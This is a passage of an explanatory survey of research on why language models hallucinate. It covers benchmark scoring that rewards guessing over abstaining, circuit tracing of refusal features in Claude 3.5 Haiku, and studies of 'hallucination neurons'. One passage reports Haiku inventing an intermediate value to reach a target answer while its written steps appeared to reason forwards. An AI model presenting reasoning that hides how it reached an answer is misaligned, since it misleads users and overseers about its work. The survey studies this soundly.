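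In a talk, Vempala described the work in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as "entirely theoretical". The revised paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), cites a later empirical study that largely confirmed the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. The theory also fits familiar cases. For example, national capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, and models rarely get them wrong.

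Rarity in the training data does less to explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, since authors publicize their work and most titles should appear several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, and they class invented references as errors due to a poor model. They put letter-counting errors in the same category. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one.

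These explanations are plausible, but they make the general theory hard to refute. A high singleton rate predicts errors, but researchers can attribute almost any error to a "poor model" after it occurs.

### Why post-training leaves models guessing

Post-training can reduce hallucinations, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. It could also teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests score such a model lower than one that guesses. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench could give any credit for abstaining, and it may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

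OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and did not answer the other 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

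p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the cost at this threshold as 2, apparently a slip, and the *Nature* version corrects it to 3.) At t = 0.5 the cost is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

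School exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, and some hallucination tests do too. Kalai and colleagues further propose that the test's instructions state the penalty and that developers apply it to the benchmarks they already compete on. A separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test still rewards guessing.

They tried this on all 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell in the table gives the average score without this check and then with it:

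| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9% of the questions. It also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the scoring subtracted a point for each error, the check improved every model's score.

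Stating the rule helped even without the check, most of all for Grok 4, but the models followed it imperfectly. When errors cost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. (SimpleQA has some flawed questions, about 3% by the estimate in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, but this is too few to explain such results.)

The experiment shows that a useful safeguard can look bad when models are scored on accuracy. It doesn't show that accuracy-based tests caused the guessing, because the researchers changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training. A direct test would be to post-train copies of one base model under different scoring rules and compare how often each copy invents answers.

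Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well on a test with explicit rules may not do so in ordinary conversation. They add that counting each answer as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores useful partial answers, such as "some time in autumn" for Kalai's birthday. Web search leaves fewer facts unknown, but when a search finds nothing, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

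### How often current models invent answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already deducts points for errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining, which matches the proposed rule at t = 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

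In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 44 by September 2026. This rise could reflect developers responding to tests that punish errors, but models that know more would also score higher.

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with these. The table compares two leading models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November. The shares marked "about" follow from the published figures and are rounded, and the last row applies the penalty for t = 0.75:

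| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Unanswered or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score, errors cost 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score if errors cost 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of all the models, yet it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Users might prefer Claude if they can check the answers, but would probably be better off with Gemini if they can't. The questions are deliberately difficult, so neither error rate predicts how often the model is wrong in everyday use.

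Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. For Claude Fable 5.1 this is about 22 out of 32, or 69%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern in April. Artificial Analysis gave it the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and left only about 6% without a full answer.

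Differences this large between leading models suggest that much of the hallucination in finished products depends on how readily a model declines to answer, which developers can change. The statistical theory helps to explain why they might not have changed it, and why a base model invents dates for people like the obscure botanist. But Kalai and colleagues designed their analysis to apply to any language model, not only transformers, so it can't identify the attention blocks and neurons that produced "14 March 1871" or explain why the model produced that date rather than another. Researchers have to trace the model's computation on that prompt to find out.

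## Can a tool trace how a model came to invent an answer?

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for diagramming the steps between a prompt and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and includes a case study on invented answers.

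### From a prompt to a diagram

The method starts with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features but doesn't show how an MLP layer computed it. A transcoder instead reads what goes into the MLP layer and predicts what comes out, with sparse features in place of the layer's neurons. Anthropic uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. For the third layer, for example,

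MLP output at layer 3 ≈ D₁f₁ + D₂f₂ + D₃f₃

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the active features at layers 1, 2 and 3, and the matrices hold the directions these features write at layer 3. Training balances error against sparsity, as for a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy.

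Ameisen and colleagues then swap the transcoder for the model's MLP layers. This "replacement model" can run without them, but its errors build up from layer to layer. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token was the same as the original's only half of the time. (The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with high confidence.)

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. They run the original, record how far each reconstruction is off, and add the difference back as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their recorded values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is now a simple product:

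influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's input is the sum of such influences from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. The feature is active if this sum passes its threshold. An attribution graph shows all of this for one prompt, with an arrow for each influence.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It scales the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, then multiplies them along each path. Suppose features for Michael Jordan supply half of the input to a "basketball" feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the score of the word "basketball". That path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If a direct arrow adds 0.1, the total influence of the Jordan features on the answer is 0.3. With A for the table of scaled arrows, the influence over paths of every length is

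B = A + A² + A³ + …

The program keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features using the passages that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand.

The resulting graph describes the corrected replacement, which may reach the same output as Claude through different steps. Each path is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test in the original model. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for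 California, Haiku's output became "Sacramento".

### A refusal that is on by default

When Haiku was given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". Michael Batkin is a made-up name, but sentences like this nearly always continue with a sport, so one would expect a pretrained model to guess one. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku, in its role as a chat assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They traced the first word of the apology.

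The researchers found two competing paths. Features for sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards the apology and has the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features also fire in other conversations where an assistant questions a premise or lacks information. They seem to be on by default, because they get direct input from features that are active in almost any chat. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen them, and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

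The model can then answer a question only if something turns off the default "can't answer" features. In the graph for "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.

The same mechanism could explain a real hallucination. When the researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the earlier examples were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan, while none were active in the Batson prompt. Recognizing Karpathy's name seems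 to have suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

The following table illustrates this with made-up numbers for a single "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1:

| Input to "can't answer" | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan | Andrej Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the chat format | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| From "unfamiliar name" | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| From "known answer" | 0 | −5 | −3 |
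| Sum | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Resulting activation | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The Karpathy column is close to the threshold. Halving the "known answer" signal there would raise the sum to 2 and turn the refusal back on, but halving it in the Jordan column would raise the sum only to 0.5.

### What happened when the researchers switched the features

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in Haiku itself:

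| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | "Known answer" up | Invents an answer |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" down | Sometimes answers with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Karpathy's paper | "Known answer" far down | Eventually refuses |
| Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" up | Does not refuse |

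The first four results fit the account, but the last does not. If unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal, turning up the unfamiliar-name features should have made the model refuse, unless the known-answer signal for Jordan is strong enough to cancel their effect. The researchers also had to push the features far above their normal activations to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

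The experiments also address only why the model answered, not why it produced that title. Lindsey and colleagues think the title is a plausible guess for a model that associates Karpathy with deep learning. This is reasonable, but they infer it from his reputation rather than from a traced path. The explanation for the obscure botanist's invented birthday has a similar gap. Under the circuit's default, an unfamiliar name should lead to a refusal, so an engineer would first have to find out why the model answered anyway.

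### Signals for familiar names in other models

Four months before Anthropic's papers, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers then looked for SAE features that tell these groups apart at the last token of the name:

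separation = share of known names on which the feature fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

For the "unknown" feature, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose the highest-ranked, which excludes a feature that responds only to basketball players. The best "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model fired on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

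Next, the researchers asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown items. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of them. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The vectors added to turn up these features were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the results mainly show what the features can do. The researchers also edited the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, a test that is more informative about what the features ordinarily do. Refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

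These SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their features affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produced a signal for familiar names and that post-training connected it to refusing.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" feature affects attention, which Anthropic's graphs could not have shown because they hold attention fixed. Some attention heads in the later layers normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. Turning up the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous. So an unfamiliar name may trigger a refusal and also make it harder for the model to retrieve what it has learned about the person.

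A model that recognizes a name may still be unable to recall a particular fact about its owner. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict which of a chat model's answers are wrong. The best one in a small Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.73. It also activates on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model thus has some signal of an upcoming error, but the signal doesn't reliably stop it from answering.

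### A different order of events

A study of ten open models from September 2026 gives a different picture. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked questions that have no definite answer and questions about passages that lack the necessary information. Before the model writes anything, they compare two scores:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an admission of ignorance

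The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, the margin was 3.25, so the most likely start of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the most likely admission.

The margin is almost exactly a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks, so the researchers can see where it builds up. They report that earlier layers push towards an answer, and that signals for abstaining appear later and are often too weak to reverse the push. In Anthropic's account, by contrast, the model refuses by default, and recognition has to overcome that refusal.

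To find the responsible components, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP block a dial between 0 and 1. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with pressure to open all dials and once with pressure to close them. A component counts as promoting answers if its dial stays open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its dial stays closed under pressure to open. In the median model, these two groups made up about 5% of all components.

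The second label, "abstention", may be misleading. By the study's derivation, training tends to close the dials of components that push more towards an answer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Such components don't necessarily promote abstention where it is needed. This may explain why strengthening the "abstention" components a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered.

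The two accounts may both be right, because the studies differ in the models they use, the questions they ask and the parts of the model they measure. "Who will win the 2060 World Cup?" contains no unfamiliar name, so little in it may strengthen a default refusal. A whole MLP block can also contain both "can't answer" features and features that suppress them, and its total contribution would hide both. Tracing the same prompts with both methods in one model would show whether the accounts disagree.

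### How much of the computation a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and the cases they published come from the successes. An engineer who traces an invented answer can therefore expect to learn little in most cases.

Error nodes are one reason, because nothing leads into them and an engineer who follows a path back to one cannot go further. Ameisen and colleagues measure this problem with two scores, each with a best value of 1. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features or tokens rather than errors. (It is unrelated to the completeness score that Arora and colleagues use for circuits.) The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output an engineer can trace all the way back to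 the prompt. In an example graph from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 but the replacement score was only 0.61, because a path with several steps has several chances to run into an error node.

Unusual prompts make this worse. When a user scrambled the letters in a request for password-stealing software, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

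Pruning also lowers completeness. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the 55-node graph left by the default settings.

The first version of the method did not explain attention. The researchers asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that information from the letter B led to the answer "B". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened when attention selected which option to draw information from. In the rental contract example, if a summary gives the notice period as 60 days because the model copied the number from another clause, the graph would show the copying but not why attention went to the wrong clause. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) added a way to explain attention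 patterns by the features that interact to produce them.

A more basic problem for hallucinations is that attribution graphs show only active features by default. In the Karpathy case, the "can't answer" features mattered because they were suppressed, so the graph would not show them as a cause of the invented title. Lindsey and colleagues found them by pairing a prompt that had a known name with one that had an unknown name, then examining features active in at least one prompt of each pair. An engineer investigating a new hallucination would also need a similar prompt that the model handles well, and tens of millions of inactive features could matter.

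### Does the model use the path in the graph?

A transcoder can predict an MLP layer's output correctly without computing it the way the layer does. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this because their features can skip layers. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version replaced this path with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it hides an interaction in which the features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the model works this way, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

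Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. They ranked pairs of features by influence in the graph, and again by how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew over the following layers.

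The test method also guarantees some agreement between the graph and the model. During an intervention, the researchers hold the affected features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so within that range the direct effects must match the graph. They usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Changes in the model's final answer are therefore better evidence than changes in nearby features, and the Batkin and Karpathy experiments did change the final answer.

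### The work behind each graph

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and Ameisen and colleagues say it takes considerable time and effort to understand. Researchers have to group the features by hand because no automatic method the team tried worked well enough in all its cases. One difficulty is that the features are often too specific. For example, the team found twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during", but no single "say during" feature was active on all of them.

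Other groups can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend circuit tracing. This shows that the method works outside Anthropic, but not that other models have the same refusal circuit.

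The tools still require transcoders for the model being traced. *Risk and Refusal*, an October 2026 study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, could not trace the models it mainly evaluated because they lacked open weights or suitable transcoders. It traced three much smaller models instead, with automatic labels for the features. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also had no transcoders, so the study analysed its responses with a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting graphs cannot show how Qwen2.5-1.5B produced those responses. The researchers describe all their graphs as showing which concepts recur, not what causes the responses.

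### When another part of the model takes over

Interventions can also mislead when the model can reach an answer in more than one way. In the Jordan prompt, one path to "basketball" depends on features for Jordan, while a more general path from the word "sport" raises the scores of all sports. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they examined.

Self-repair occurs when ablating one part of a model makes other parts contribute more. Suppose an answer leads by 5 points and one unit contributes 3 of them. Ablating that unit should cut the lead to 2. But if another unit then adds 2 more points, the lead falls only to 4, and the ablated unit seems to have contributed 1 point rather than 3.

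Part of the reaction can be arithmetic. Before a block reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by its overall size. A stream of (3, 4) has size 5, so the second entry becomes 0.8. If an ablation removes the first entry, the size drops to 4 and the second entry becomes 1, which is 25% larger, although no component has changed what it writes.

Attribution graphs partly avoid this problem because they measure each feature's contribution while the model is intact. The follow-up interventions do not avoid it completely. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed during these tests, which stops attention heads from compensating by shifting to other tokens, but the outputs of later MLP layers can still change. The results may also differ from what would happen if attention could change.

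A large gap between a unit's contribution and the effect of its ablation suggests self-repair. An engineer can check for this by ablating the unit and its suspected backup together and seeing whether the answer changes. Nguyen and colleagues adjust all their dials at once because components that interact may look unimportant when tested separately. But nobody can test every combination of 30 million features.

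### Hallucinations with other causes

The familiar-name circuit explains why a model answers a question instead of declining. Many hallucinations also involve other failures, some of which researchers understand better than others.

To complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model first gathers information about Obama in the early layers, at the position of his name. Attention in the middle layers then moves this information to the end of the prompt, where the upper layers pick out the city. Yu and colleagues, whose earlier work Ferrando and colleagues cite, proposed two ways this recall can fail: the early MLP layers may add too little information about the person, or the upper layers may pick out the wrong fact.

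Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied how much a model's wrong answers depend on the name in the prompt. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences and measured how much its predictions changed when they blocked attention from the name. The model got 8,787 sentences wrong. In 1,406 of these cases (16%), blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. The researchers call these errors associated hallucinations. In their example, a model might claim that Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together in its training text, and the same association would give the right answer to a question about where he studied.

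Associated hallucinations were hard to tell apart from correct recall inside the model. Existing detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 for them, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. When the researchers trained the model to decline, it learned to decline for 33% of associated hallucinations and 82% of the others. The similarity to correct recall is partly a result of the definition, since the researchers selected errors that depend strongly on the name. But disrupting the internal vectors at the name and at the end of the prompt also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers similarly, which the definition did not guarantee.

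Associated hallucinations mostly concern popular subjects. They made up 14% of all completions for the most popular group and 1% for the least popular, where 94% of completions were the other kind of error. The obscure botanist's birthday is probably an error of that other kind, in which the model supplies a typical date with little help from the name. Karpathy's paper looks more like an associated hallucination.

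Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that found that some attention heads use the supplied text and others use facts stored in the weights. If a model summarizing a contract changes a 30-day notice period to 60 days, the heads that bring in typical contract terms may have outweighed those that use the contract's text. This is a hypothesis until someone patches or ablates the heads on such a prompt. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues do not test it, because their passages lack the answer, whereas the contract contains it.

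Circuit tracing has explained in detail how a model does some arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path to find the last digit, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and others to estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. A fault in one path can therefore produce a wrong answer even when the others work. If multiplication works similarly, an engineer investigating why a model gave 418 for 17 times 24 would start with the paths for size, because the last digit is right. But the researchers caused the error in the sum deliberately, and natural mistakes may arise differently.

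Lindsey and colleagues also traced a written calculation in which Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps appeared to work forwards to the answer, so a reader could not have detected this from the text alone. Neither example involves recognizing a name.

The Karpathy case partly covers invented citations, since it suggests why the model offered a title at all. But that title was real, and only the link to Karpathy was false. The case study does not trace how a model composes a made-up title word by word. It also concerns a direct question, which the model can refuse with its first word. A reference in the middle of an essay comes long after the model has begun to answer, when the next expected words are an author and a title. Researchers would have to trace such a reference from the point where the citation begins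 to see whether the "can't answer" features have any influence there.

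## Are there neurons that cause hallucinations?

Circuit tracing examines one prompt at a time, so explaining another invented answer may require a new graph. In December 2025, a team at Tsinghua University looked for neurons whose activity separates wrong answers from right ones across many questions. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict its hallucinations, that these neurons make the model too ready to comply with users, and that they originate in pretraining. (This is not the Gao who led OpenAI's weight-sparse study.) Researchers in 2026 reproduced much of the prediction, but changing the neurons had mixed results.

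### From trivia questions to a few neurons

The team started with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model answered every question ten times, choosing tokens with some randomness. To exclude lucky guesses and occasional slips, the researchers kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris", because only those tokens can be false.

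Next, they measured how much each neuron adds to its layer's output at each token:

share = length of the neuron's contribution / length of the whole MLP output

If a neuron's activation is 5.7 and its output vector has length 0.2, its contribution has length 1.14. If the whole output has length 38, the neuron's share is 1.14/38, or 0.03. An activation of −5.7 gives the same share, even though the neuron's contribution then points in the opposite direction, so this measure doesn't distinguish a positive activation from a negative one of the same size.

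The researchers averaged the shares over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They trained a classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of right responses. (The formula printed in the paper reverses these two labels, but the text makes the intention clear.) The classifier multiplies each neuron's share by a weight and adds up the results. Training reduces

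loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They chose λ partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with these neurons suppressed. The procedure therefore favours neurons that the model can lose without getting worse at trivia.

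### How well the neurons predict wrong answers

The team tested the classifiers on single responses, half of them right, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ biomedical ones, and NonExist questions about made-up things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with randomly chosen neurons and then with the same number of H-neurons:

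| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 62 → 78 | 56 → 72 | 59 → 76 | 81 → 91 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 61 → 81 | 57 → 71 | 53 → 70 | 57 → 87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 62 → 77 | 60 → 71 | 56 → 71 | 57 → 72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 65 → 84 | 59 → 69 | 62 → 72 | 58 → 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 56 → 70 | 53 → 63 | 53 → 66 | 51 → 43 |
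| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 68 → 83 | 59 → 67 | 67 → 74 | 70 → 97 |

The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B used only about nine of the model's 458,752 neurons. It did well for its size on real questions but worse than chance on made-up ones, which contradicts the paper's statement that H-neurons beat random neurons in every setting. Elsewhere, classifiers trained on trivia questions also worked on biomedical ones, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

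Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer. They trained similar classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually gave right answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

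The two results may be compatible, because Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Their tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and deciding whether code has a security flaw. A model that calls a neutral sentence positive has made a mistake without inventing a fact. H-neurons may therefore detect invented facts across factual questions, but not errors in general. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

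### Two neurons with the same signal

A successful classifier doesn't show that its neurons are special. Suppose neurons A and B are almost equally active on every answer, and a good detector needs a score of twice that activity. The classifier can get it in several ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score when both activities are 1.5 | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
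| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so a trivial difference decides which neuron the classifier keeps. If B is 1% more active than A in the training data, a weight of 1.98 on B gives the same scores as a weight of 2 on A, so the classifier keeps B and gives A a weight of zero. With another sample of questions, it might keep A and drop B. A penalty on squared weights, called L2, would keep both neurons.

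An engineer who sees only the result might make four claims about B:

  1. It predicts hallucination. This is true, but it is equally true of A.

  2. It is the only place where the signal sits. This is false, because A carries the same signal.

  3. It influences hallucination. The classifier cannot settle this, because it uses only the neurons' activity. A and B may write different vectors into the residual stream, or both may follow a third neuron that does the work.

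  4. It explains hallucination. For this, the engineer would also have to show what activates B, what B does to later layers, and that little else is needed.

Detection requires only that a neuron predict hallucination. Localization requires that the signal sit in the chosen neurons and not equally well in others.

### The 2026 re-examination

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested both claims in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They replicated the detection result. Classifiers using two to nine of each model's 348,160 neurons reached AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.97 and 0.96 on BioASQ, and 0.63 and 0.61 on NQ-Open.

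They say these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, a different measure. On TriviaQA, their classifier for Gemma had a balanced accuracy of 71%, against 77% in the original study. They also counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a question the model declined ten times would have entered their data as a hallucination.

To test localization in Gemma, they first looked for near-duplicates of the selected neurons. They then repeated the selection on resampled data and measured the overlap between the resulting sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten neurons that share six score 6/14, or 0.43. Last, they retrained the classifier with the L2 penalty and checked whether the same neurons still had the largest weights.

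| Dataset | Selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with another | Similarity between resamples | Selected neurons also top-ranked with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 closely resembled at least one neuron outside the selected set. Two neurons correlated at 0.7 are much less alike than A and B, but the other two tests also suggest that the classifier picks from groups of partly interchangeable neurons.

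Transfer between datasets gives more direct evidence. The sets selected for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neuron in common, yet the NQ-Open classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. The signal must therefore be available in at least two separate places. (The classifier ranked the answers well but put its cutoff in the wrong place, so its balanced accuracy was only 54%.)

The choice of neurons is not completely arbitrary. In Gemma, the sets selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than two random selections would. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in the set for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest studying it on its own but did not ablate it separately.

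### Would random neurons do as well?

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how well selected and random sets of neurons detected wrong answers. It tested four models on about 21,000 medical questions each, taking all the neurons from one layer. Selected sets did better with fewer than about 50 neurons, but random sets did about as well by around 300. In Llama 3.1 8B, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.863 for the best classifier. This fits the H-neurons results, since choosing neurons carefully should matter most for a classifier with only nine.

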